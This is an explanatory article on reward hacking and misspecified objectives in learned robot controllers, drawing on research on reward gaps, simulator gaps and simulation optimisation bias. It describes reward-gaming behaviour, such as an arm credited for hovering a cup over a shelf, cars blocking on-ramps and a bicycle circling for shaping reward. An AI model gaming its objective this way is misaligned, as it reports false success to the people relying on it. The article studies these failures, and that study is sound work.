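# Reward hacking and misspecified objectives as causes of inflated simulated performance in learned controllers

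## How a learned controller is scored, and how the score can exceed its real performance

A learned controller is a computer program that operates a machine, such as a walking robot or a mechanical arm, using a rule it learned from experience. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher numbers. Most of this training takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would move. Developers often test the finished controller in a simulator too, and the score they report can be far higher than the machine achieves in use. This can happen because the scoring rewards something other than the task, or because the simulator behaves differently from the physical world.

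### Training in a simulator

Researchers call the learned rule a policy. It takes in what the controller senses, such as joint angles and camera images, and outputs a command to the motors. The reward function is the formula that produces the number at each step. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning programs, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

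The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ slightly below 1, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99 and fifty steps a second, a reward that arrives one second later counts about 60% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. The search uses no other description of the task, so a requirement that the designer left out of the reward formula has no direct influence on the outcome.

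A simulator computes how the state of the robot and its surroundings changes after each action, and what the sensors would report. Both computations are approximate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), lists perfectly rigid bodies, motors that respond instantly, and reduced models of friction and contact among the usual simplifications.

Engineers accept these simplifications because training on a real robot is slow and damages the machine. A walking robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (Bao, Peng and Zhou, 2025) equates with months of continuous operation on hardware. The robot would wear out and fall repeatedly, and someone would have to watch it and set it back on its feet. Simulated falls do no damage. Graphics processors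 can also run thousands of simulated environments in parallel, a development that *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) traces. In *XMimic and XSoma*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to a preset walking target in 0.77 minutes on four data-centre processors.

A simulator also exposes exact quantities, such as the position of every object or the force of every collision. Reward formulas often use these quantities, although a physical robot can at best estimate them.

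Developers may report the return itself as the score, but for robot arms they more often report a success rate, the share of rollouts (single runs of the policy) in which the robot completes the task. A separate rule, the success checker, reads the simulator's state and labels each rollout a success or a failure. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) stresses the difference between a reward, which is a training signal, and a metric, which is a claim about performance, and counts confusing the two among the most common causes of bad research in the field.

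### The proxy reward and the true objective

The true objective is what the designer wants done. The proxy reward is the formula the designer writes down and optimises instead. Some aims are hard to express in a formula. Others are easy to express, but an untrained policy achieves them so rarely that rewarding them alone gives the search nothing to start from. Designers then add rewards for intermediate progress, and each addition is another way the formula can differ from the aim.

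Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, means scoring well on the proxy reward while failing the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) first defined it formally in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

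Control engineers usually write the formula as a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so the controller minimises it. A typical cost function adds the distance from a target to a penalty for motor effort, and if the penalty is too large, standing still minimises the cost. The whole objective, including the rule for adding up rewards over time, is also called a utility function. A misspecified utility function ranks some behaviours differently from how the designer would. Misspecification is a property of the formula and exists before training, whereas reward hacking is something a trained policy does. A misspecified formula may do no harm if training never reaches the behaviours it misranks.

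Definitions also differ over how bad the result has to be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than a base policy, which is some reference behaviour such as typical human driving.

### The reward gap and the simulator gap

Three measurements are enough to work out how much each cause contributes to an inflated score: the proxy score in simulation, the true result in simulation, and the true result in reality.

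(proxy score in simulation) − (true result in reality)
= [(proxy score in simulation) − (true result in simulation)]
+ [(true result in simulation) − (true result in reality)]

The first bracket is the reward gap and the second is the simulator gap. The equation holds because the middle quantity cancels. It is useful because it identifies that quantity, which neither the reported score nor a trial on the robot provides. Measuring it requires scoring the simulated runs again by the true objective.

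The terms must be on one scale before they can be subtracted. Bista's textbook gives an invented example of a network controller that earns a reward of 18.7, against 14.2 for a hand-written rule. The slowest 5% of traffic is delayed by more than 31.8 milliseconds under the controller, against 19.5 under the rule. The higher reward clearly comes with worse service, but milliseconds can't be subtracted from reward points. The usual solution is to convert each measure into a success rate, which here could be the share of episodes in which the delay stays under an agreed limit.

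In an invented example, a team trains a robot arm to set a cup on a shelf. The reward is one point if the cup ends the run within three centimetres of a mark, measured horizontally, and zero otherwise, so the average return is a success rate. In simulation, the policy earns the point in 95 of 100 runs. A team member watches the recordings and finds that in 70 of the runs the cup stands on the shelf and the gripper has let go. On the physical arm, from the same starting positions, the policy succeeds by that same standard in 40 of 100 runs. The score overstates the real result by 55 percentage points, of which 25 are reward gap (95 − 70) and 30 are simulator gap (70 − 40).

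These two parts need different repairs. In the 25 falsely credited runs, the arm merely holds the cup over the mark. This behavior would persist in a perfect simulator and on hardware, where the same rule would also credit it. The other 30 points come from cups that slip or tip on the real shelf. These failures occur only on the physical arm, so reviewing recordings of the simulated runs would not reveal them.

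The division depends somewhat on where the team measures the reward gap. Suppose the team applied its reward rule to the physical arm and the rule credited 60 runs, because some of the held cups slipped out before the end. The reward gap on hardware would then be 20 points (60 minus 40) and the fall in proxy score from simulator to arm would be 35, but the total would still be 55. Some definitions also don't count every reward gap as reward hacking. If a base policy had set down the cup in 50 of 100 simulated runs, the trained policy's 70 would be an improvement, so *Correlated Proxies* would not count it as reward hacking, even though 25 points of its score would still be false.

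Current benchmarks contain such reward gaps. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared success checkers with the written instructions for 142 tasks in three simulated suites. One checker counts a bottle as shaken when the robot has only lifted it three centimetres off the table. Another counts a computer mouse as placed on a stand as soon as the gripper is commanded to open, and the run ends with the mouse still in the gripper, 21 centimetres up. The audit found 61 distinct defects, of which 40 credited incomplete runs and 21 rejected valid ones. Errors in opposite directions offset each other in an average, so the reward gap can be near zero even when many verdicts are wrong. When Song and colleagues rescored the runs of released policies with repaired checkers, the verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a policy's runs.

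The simulator gap can also be negative. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that places a can correctly in a basket. The physics engine then detects a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket wall and removes it in a single four-millisecond step, which throws the can out at 22 metres per second. The benchmark records a failure. After a correction to the engine, the same policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new runs, compared with 89 before. Such a fault lowers the true result in simulation and can mask another fault that raises it.

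The performance gap, a related measure in robotics, is easy to confuse with the simulator gap. Aljalbout and colleagues define it as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality, using the same reward formula for both. An arm that held the cup over the mark equally often in simulation and in reality would therefore have a performance gap of zero and still not do its job.

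### Whether exploiting a simulator fault is reward hacking

Researchers disagree about whether exploiting simulator errors counts as reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues include it because they take a task's specification to cover the training environment as well as the reward. Under their definition, a simulated walker that slides along the ground by exploiting a physics bug has gamed its specification. Skalse and colleagues' formal definition compares two reward functions within one fixed environment, so it does not cover errors in the environment. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) calls the exploitation of such errors "simulator exploitation" and treats reward hacking as a related problem. Bista also lists reward hacking and simulator bugs as separate kinds of failure.

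Dharna and colleagues distinguish faulty rewards from faulty environments by how developers fix them. Developers generally fix a faulty reward by changing what earns reward, and a faulty environment by fixing the bug or enforcing the missing rule. Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy", and one of their cases shows why. Programs learning to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II ran out of the zone in which they had control, and the game's built-in AI then fought in their place. The developers changed the boundary rule, so the case is classed as a faulty environment. If they had penalised the handover instead, it would be classed as a faulty reward.

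The two gaps are distinguished by whether the simulated run would satisfy the designer if it were real. A walker that slides along the ground looks wrong even in simulation, so its points belong to the reward gap, even if a physics bug makes the sliding possible. If another walker has a good gait that works only because the simulated floor grips better than a real one, its points belong to the simulator gap. Classifying the points by the repair someone chose afterwards helps little in working out how much of a score is false.

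### Inflation without exploitation

Exploitation means that training has moved the policy towards a fault because the fault raises the score. Scores can also be too high, or otherwise wrong, without this happening. Checking a policy that never trained against the score helps distinguish the two cases. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations lost objects in the same way as the learned policies, which suggests an error in the engine rather than something the policies had learned.

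Overfitting to test scenes can inflate a score even when the reward and the physics have no faults. CALVIN is a benchmark in which a simulated arm carries out chains of five instructions. During training, its blocks may start anywhere within a range, but the standard test always starts them at the same positions. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) drew new positions from the training range and changed nothing else. One policy's average fell from 4.17 completed instructions to 3.14, and the averages of two earlier policies fell by 0.75 and 0.50. The new positions were as familiar to the policies as the old ones, so the drops reflect a fit to the particular test.

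Luck can also inflate a score. Results vary with the seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. If a policy succeeds 70% of the time in the long run, its measured success rate over 100 runs has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A team that tests ten equally good policies like this and reports the best result can expect a figure of about 77%. (Choosing the policy that looks best in an imperfect simulator adds a separate, systematic overestimate, known as simulation optimisation bias.) Many published improvements are small enough for luck to matter. On LIBERO, the most heavily used robot-arm benchmark in their audit, Jiang and colleagues could establish statistical significance for only 19.8% of claimed records from the published averages. Many of the others may well be real, but an average alone is often not enough to show it.

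Unrealistic sensor noise in a simulator can also inflate a policy's score, without the policy exploiting a loophole. Real sensor errors vary with motion, temperature and lighting, and they carry over from one moment to the next. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, many simulators add only simple random errors of constant spread. A policy trained on such readings may fail with a real camera because it has never encountered readings that bad.

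The simulator gap includes, by definition, the effect of any noise that the simulator leaves out. Depending on how it is measured, it can also include the effects of familiar scenes and lucky seeds. If the team with the cup judges the same 100 simulated runs that produced its reported score, favourable scenes and good luck raise both simulated figures. Their effects largely cancel out of the reward gap but add to the drop between simulation and the physical arm. The 30-point drop may therefore reflect chance and overfitting as well as errors in the physics, and the policy may have learned to exploit only some of those errors, or none. Using new scenes and new seeds for the simulated measurements would remove much of the chance and overfitting before the physical test.

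## Theory: when raising an imperfect reward lowers the intended result

The reward gap would exist even in a perfect simulator, and the main theorems about it assume one. In these theorems the environment is fixed, and the proxy reward and the true objective are two functions of the same states and actions. The theorems describe how the true return (the return computed from the true objective) changes as training raises the proxy return. This change depends on which policies training can reach, where training starts and how far it goes.

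### Why almost any proxy can misrank policies

Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, A and B, such that A has the higher return under one reward function and B has the higher return under the other. Otherwise, the pair is unhackable. If the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair, no change of policy within the set can raise the proxy return and lower the true return.

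A pair of reward functions can be unhackable in two uninteresting ways. Both may rank every policy identically, or one may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. In either case, raising the return under one function can't lower it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other pairs are unhackable when the policy set includes all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random with any probabilities. The theorem holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

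Their example of a cleaning robot helps show why random choice matters. A house has an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values cleaning each room at one point. The proxy gives one point for the attic, one for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. Without random choice, the robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has eight possible policies. This proxy is unhackable over those policies because leaving out one room of equal value can produce ties but never reverses a ranking. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more.

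Now suppose the robot can choose at random. One policy cleans only the attic, with probability 0.6, so its expected score is 0.6 under both the two-room proxy and the true objective. Another policy cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, so its expected score is 0.5 under the proxy and 1.5 under the true objective. The first policy scores higher under the proxy but lower under the true objective, so the two reward functions are hackable over this larger set of policies, although they were unhackable over the original eight.

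The general proof depends on the return being linear in visit frequencies. A policy's visit frequency for a state and an action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The return is then a weighted sum:

return = sum over all states and actions of (visit frequency × reward)

A policy can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and a reward function as a direction. The return measures how far the point lies along that direction. If the true objective points north and the proxy north-east, a short step east-south-east raises the proxy return and lowers the true one, because it moves the point farther along the north-east direction but also farther south. Any two different directions allow a step like this. The set of all stochastic policies has an interior, and from a point in the interior a small enough step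 in any available direction reaches another policy. The problem is absent only when the two reward functions point the same way or one of them is trivial and has no direction.

Skalse and colleagues obtained the same result even when they excluded poor policies by considering only those within any fixed margin of the best return. They also obtained it for policies that are almost deterministic. The result holds in both cases because each set still contains policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

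For a finite set of policies, the result is weaker. If at least two of the policies differ in their visit frequencies, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor identical in its ranking. The proof gradually rotates the reward direction until two policies that had different returns are tied, and stops before their order reverses. However, an engineer's own formula may not be such a partner. The partner also need not be a simplification, meaning a formula that ties some policies the original separates and otherwise keeps its ranking. Simplifications require further conditions, and some reward functions have only the trivial one. Other reward functions can have few nontrivial simplifications. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible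 orderings. In each of the 12, a designer can tie only one of the six pairs of policies without making all four equal.

### Why "hackable" does not mean "will be hacked"

A proxy and a true reward are hackable if they rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, but training may never move from the better policy to the worse one. The two-room proxy is hackable, yet a cleaning robot trained to optimise it fully always cleans the attic and the bedroom. It earns at least two of the three true points whether or not it cleans the kitchen, which is more than either of the random policies earned (0.6 and 1.5).

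Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition treats all disagreements between the proxy and true rewards alike, although only some matter in practice. A robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would give such a policy a low score. Skalse and colleagues are more concerned about simple behaviours that earn a low proxy return and a high true one. Training may find these first, which leads developers to trust the proxy, and then move on to behaviours with a higher proxy return and a lower true one. A more realistic measure would weight each misranked pair of policies by the chance that training encounters it, but this requires assumptions about the training process that the theorem does not need.

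### Measuring a proxy against a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, rejects unhackability as too strict to distinguish a sensible proxy from a bad one. Its alternative starts from how designers usually choose a proxy, which is to picture some typical behaviour and look for a formula that tracks the aim under that behaviour. In the paper's traffic control example, the true objective is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average vehicle speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed goes with shorter commuting time.

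The paper counts a policy as reward hacking if it was optimised for a reasonable proxy of the true reward but earns a lower true return than the base policy. A formula counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Here, the base policy is a model of human driving. The correlation requirement excludes cases such as the true reward with its sign reversed, which would certainly do damage if optimised but which nobody would have thought a reasonable proxy. Optimising a genuine proxy can still reduce the true return. In the traffic example, self-driving cars learn to block the on-ramps, so vehicles on the motorway speed up while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so the correlation measured on human driving gave no information about that situation.

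The paper's main theorem limits the damage by how far the new policy's visits depart from those of the base policy:

(true gain ÷ σ_true) ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain ÷ σ_proxy) − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's average return per step minus the base policy's. Each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward over the state-action pairs the base policy visits. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the two policies' visits differ. It is one less than the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the new policy's squared visit frequency divided by the base policy's visit frequency. It is zero when both policies visit every pair equally often, and it grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on pairs the base policy rarely visits.

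The bound is easier to understand if the proxy is split into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder averages to zero over the base policy's visits. A new policy can raise the proxy return without raising the true return by spending more time where the remainder is high. Its divergence from the base policy limits how much of the proxy gain can come this way.

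In an invented example, the correlation is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6, and two policies each raise the proxy return by two standard deviations. The first policy spends a quarter of its time in situations that took up 1% of the base policy's time. The second spends half its time in a different set of situations that also took up 1%. Both otherwise divide their time in the same proportions as the base policy. The first policy's χ² is about 5.8, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The second policy's χ² is about 24, and the bound allows a true loss of up to about 1.2 standard deviations. The second policy may well have improved too, but the bound does not guarantee it.

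If the new policy does anything that the base policy never did, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. This is a serious limitation for learned controllers, because engineers often use reinforcement learning to find movements that no existing controller makes. The bound also requires an estimate of r, which means measuring the true objective on at least some runs of the base policy.

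The theorem concerns the states a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes there. *Correlated Proxies* proves that limits on changes to the actions alone can't provide a comparable guarantee in general. One of its examples is a controller that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients under a proxy that emphasises the cost of the insulin. Giving slightly less at each step hardly changes the distribution of actions, but over time the patients' glucose moves far outside the healthy range. (The bound also suggests a training method, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy's visits.)

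### Why the true return can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why a proxy may work well for much of training and then fail. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the visit frequencies of all policies form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Karwowski and colleagues assume that training moves roughly in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. If training starts inside the polytope and the angle between the proxy and the true objective is less than 90 degrees, both returns rise at first. Eventually the path reaches a face and has to turn along it. It then follows whichever permitted direction raises the proxy return fastest, and the true return may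 fall in that direction.

A simplified cleaning robot reproduces the effect. The robot divides its time between vacuuming, polishing and standing idle. For each hour, the owner values vacuuming at 2 and polishing at 1, while the proxy assigns 2 to vacuuming and 3 to polishing. At first the robot idles 80% of the time. The steepest path up the proxy converts every five minutes of idling into four minutes of polishing and one of vacuuming, which raises both scores. Once no idle time is left, the robot can raise the proxy further only by replacing vacuuming with polishing, which lowers the owner's score. The table puts both scores on a scale from 0 (always idle) to 100 (the best possible).

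| Stage of training | Vacuuming | Polishing | Idle | Proxy score | True score | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 10% | 80% | 17 | 15 | 2 |
| No idle time left | 26% | 74% | 0% | 91 | 63 | 28 |
| Proxy fully optimised | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100 | 50 | 50 |

The reward gap grows throughout, but the true score falls only in the second stretch. A developer who plotted only the proxy score would see steady improvement even after the true score began to fall. The final policy is still far better than the starting one, so under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* this would not count as reward hacking if the starting policy were the reference.

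As the path turns from face to face, the proxy return generally rises more slowly per unit of distance, because the path points further from the proxy's direction. The further it turns, the more likely it is to move against the true objective. A fall in the true return is therefore more likely late in training, and less likely when the angle between the two reward functions is small.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small artificial environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 cells, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true objective, and blended the two in different proportions to make proxies at various distances from it. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as the proxy was optimised further. That count includes falls of any size. The percentage also depends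 on drawing the reward functions at random, whereas an engineer may revise a formula after watching the robot. The result is good evidence that the effect doesn't need specially constructed examples, but a poor estimate of how often it occurs in robotics.

The geometry also gives a stopping rule. Developers first choose θ, the largest angle by which they think the proxy could differ from the true objective. They stop training when the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its value away from any face. In the cleaning example, the gain drops to about 0.33 times that value when the idle time runs out, so for any θ above about 19 degrees, the rule would stop training there and keep the true score at 63.

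The rule prevented every fall in true return in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops as soon as any objective within the angle θ would begin to suffer, even if most of the others might still have improved. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true return may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Estimating θ also takes some independent knowledge of the true objective, as estimating r does for the bound in *Correlated Proxies*.

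### Paying for progress

Rewards for intermediate progress, a practice that researchers call reward shaping, can change which policy is best.

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give a small example. A bicycle can move forwards and backwards along a line of four positions, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so a round trip adds 1 point. Riding straight to the goal from the first position gives 3 × 2 + 100 = 106 points. One round trip on the way raises the total to 107, and a hundred raise it to 206. Without discounting, the best policy never reaches the goal. In the well-known real case, from the 1990s, a simulated bicycle circled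 its starting point.

Discounting can hide the fault. With γ = 0.99, shuttling forever between the first two positions is worth about 51 points and riding straight to the goal about 103, so riding to the goal scores higher. With γ = 0.996, shuttling is worth about 126 and the direct ride about 105. The bonus is the same in both cases, so whether it does harm depends on γ, which engineers often adjust for other reasons.

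The repair is to charge for retreat as well as paying for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this in general. The designer gives each state a number, its potential φ, which is higher nearer the goal, and adds this to the reward for each step:

γ × φ(next state) − φ(state)

With γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four positions, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. A round trip then earns (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as before the designer added anything to the reward.

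Over a longer run almost everything cancels. The additions over three steps, with discounting, are:

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] = γ³φ(s₃) − φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. In a task that never ends, the term for the last state shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. This leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also gives this result for random starting states. Single steps around a loop may still earn a positive bonus, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, but the loop can't earn more in total as a result.

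Tasks that end need an extra condition because the potential of the last state stays in the total reward. If a crash and a success both end the episode and the crash state has the higher potential, the shaping adds more reward for crashing. The usual solution is to give every final state a potential of zero. In the bicycle example, the last step then earns 100 − 9 = 91, and the direct ride earns 3 × 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without shaping.

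A constant shift leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the shaped and original rewards are one of the identically ranked pairs that Skalse and colleagues' theorem permits. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: if the designer assumes nothing about how the environment behaves or about the original reward, only potential-based additions and rescaling the whole reward are certain to preserve the best policies.

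The guarantee is relative to the original reward. If that reward already favors holding a cup over a shelf instead of setting it down, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake. The guarantee also covers only how policies compare, not which of them training will find. Robotics researchers had mostly used ordinary shaping, which has no such guarantee, when *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared the two forms on a humanoid robot. It found that the potential-based form sped up learning only marginally but was much less sensitive to the size of the bonus.

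### Bad rewards and failed learning can look the same

A controller may do the wrong thing because it optimised a bad reward well or because it optimised a tolerable reward badly. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, a teaching tool for reinforcement learning, separates these cases in a world small enough to solve exactly. A program starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and must reach the opposite corner, eight steps away. Two cells are pits, each four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.95.

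Jueng changed the pit's reward from −10 to +5 and trained the program by Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each cell. After 600 episodes, the learned policy led the program into a pit for all ten random seeds. This looks like reward hacking, and Jueng admits first reading it that way.

That reading is wrong, because the program received less reward than it could have under the reward function it was given. The route to the goal is worth 10 × 0.95⁷ minus about 0.60 in discounted step penalties, or 6.38. The route to a pit with reward R is worth 0.857R − 0.285, which is about 4.0 for R = 5. The pits are close to the start, and entering one ends the episode, so the program rarely reached the goal and learned too little about its value. The two routes are worth the same when R = 7.774. For smaller R, the best policy still goes to the goal, so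 choosing a pit is a failure of learning.

At R = 20 the pit is worth 16.86, and walking into it is the best possible policy. The program again did so with all ten seeds. This is the same behaviour as with the pit at +5, but the remedy is different. More exploration could lead the program to the goal when the pit is worth +5, but at +20 better learning only makes the program more reliable at finding the pit, so the designer has to change the reward.

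Jueng's distinction concerns the best policy, but the +5 reward also contributed to the learning method's failure by making the problem harder. Under the original reward, wandering forever without reaching anything returns −2 and entering the pit returns about −8.9. Under the edited reward, wandering still returns −2 but entering the pit returns 4.0. The edit therefore reversed the order of these two policies, which makes the two reward functions a hackable pair as Skalse and colleagues define it. It also made the pit attractive, and learning got stuck there.

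Jueng could diagnose both cases because a computer can find the exact best policy for 25 cells. Nobody can do this for a walking robot. Engineers can still make a partial check if they have another controller that does the task properly, perhaps a hand-written one, by scoring it with the same reward formula. If this controller scores higher than the learned policy, the formula ranks the two correctly and training has failed to find a better policy. If it scores lower, the formula misranks them, and more training is unlikely to help.

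### How bad the reward has to be

None of these theorems shows how often engineers write rewards that are wrong enough to matter. Skalse and colleagues' result applies to nearly every proxy, so it can't separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* does depend on the quality of the proxy, through r, but r has to be measured on each task.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that the definition doesn't distinguish hackable pairs that lead to beneficial policies from those that lead to harmful ones. They also criticise the use of a single base policy. If the base policy is very good, doing worse than it isn't necessarily harmful. A single reference point also provides no scale, so a policy that falls just short of it and one that falls far short both count as reward hacking.

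Their own proposal uses two reference points: the value of the outcome if nobody deploys the system, and the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is far worse in most settings. In their grid world example, these values are about 7.8 and 0, so a system that achieved 3.9 would have undone half the value that existed without it. For a factory robot, the first reference point might be the line's output with the robot switched off. By that standard, a robot that scores 95% in simulation and 40% on the line may still be worth having, but one that regularly breaks the parts may not be.

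## Theory: why the best policy in a simulator is overrated, and why the simulator cannot show it

A simulator gap can appear even when the reward formula matches the task exactly. Every simulator scores some policies too high and others too low, and the policy with the highest score is probably one it scores too high. The more policies a team compares, the larger this overestimate tends to be.

### What selection alone does to a score

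Suppose a team has many policies that would all score 50 on the real machine. The simulator's score for each policy has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 10. The average policy still scores 50 in simulation, but the best of 10 scores about 65, the best of 100 about 75 and the best of 1,000 about 82, even though each would score only 50 on the real machine.

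Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied decision analysis, where people rank options by estimated value, and showed that the option with the highest estimate will, on average, be worth less than its estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, because picking the highest estimate tends to select options whose value was overestimated.

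Rerunning the winning policy with new seeds can show that its score was partly luck, but it can't reveal an error in the simulator's physics, because the same error is present in every run. The policy will keep scoring 75 even if the team reruns it a thousand times.

The size of the effect depends on three assumptions in the example. The first is that the policies have equal true values. When some policies really are better, part of the winner's lead is real. Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for three options, but a mistake in their simulation made the published figures too small. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives an average disappointment of 0.85 standard deviations of the error when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 when they lie two apart.

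The size of the overestimate also depends on how independent the policies' errors are. Similar policies are subject to similar simulator errors, and an error that raises every score equally does not affect which policy scores highest. If three quarters of the error variance were common to all the policies, the best of 100 would score about 63 on average instead of 75.

The third assumption is that errors are normally distributed, which makes very large ones rare. Software bugs can violate this assumption. Suppose the simulator is exact for 99 policies in 100 and adds 40 points to the remaining one because it exploits a bug. The average error over all policies is only 0.4 points. The best of 10 scores about 54 on average, but the best of 100 scores about 75 and the best of 1,000 almost always scores 90. High average accuracy therefore does little to protect against inflated scores. *Theoretical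 Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* likewise notes that a simulator can predict 99% of single steps correctly and still fail on one that a policy learns to visit repeatedly.

These figures don't apply directly to a training run, because they are for picking the best of a set of randomly drawn policies. Reinforcement learning changes a policy in whatever direction raises the simulated return, and some of that rise may come from the simulator's errors. Training can therefore find a large error much sooner than random drawing would.

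Smith and Winkler correct for this by moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the policies' true values also vary, around 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator's errors are as before. Half of the variance in the scores is then error, so on average half of any policy's lead over 50 comes from error. The policy with the highest score out of 100 scores about 85, but its true value is about 68. The correction works well here only because we know the size of the error.

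### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, applied this reasoning to robots whose physical parameters are uncertain. They treat the parameters, such as mass and friction, as random draws from a distribution. Write J(θ, ξ) for the return of policy θ in a simulator with parameters ξ, and J(θ) for its average over the whole distribution. An engineer can't train on every possible simulator, so training uses n sampled ones and maximises the average return over those, Ĵₙ(θ). The simulation optimisation bias is:

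bias = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ)

E stands for the average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. The left-hand term is the score that the best policy for the sample gets on that sample. The right-hand term is the best score that any single policy can get over the whole distribution.

The bias is never negative. Let θ* be the policy with the highest J. In any sample, the best score is at least the score of θ*, because θ* is one of the candidates. Averaged over all samples, the best score is therefore at least the average score of θ*, which is J(θ*). This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which for a maximum means that the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The bias is zero only if θ* has the best score with probability 1.

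Suppose a walking robot will work on a floor that is equally likely to be rough or slippery, and that it has two possible gaits. The fast gait completes every run on a rough floor and none on a slippery one, so its expected completion rate is 50%. The careful gait completes 60% of runs on either floor, so it is the better choice. An engineer who compares the gaits on a single sampled floor gets the rough one half the time, picks the fast gait and records 100%. Otherwise the engineer picks the careful gait and records 60%. The average recorded score is 80%, a bias of 20 points over the careful gait's expected 60%.

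The overestimate of the chosen policy is larger still. If θₙ is the policy that does best on the sample, then:

E[Ĵₙ(θₙ) − J(θₙ)] = bias + E[J(θ*) − J(θₙ)]

The last term can't be negative, because no policy has a higher J than θ*. In the example, the engineer's choice is worth 50% half the time and 60% the other half, or 55% on average. The recorded 80% therefore overstates it by 25 points. The bias accounts for 20 of those points, and sometimes choosing the wrong gait accounts for the other 5.

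### Training on many simulators at once

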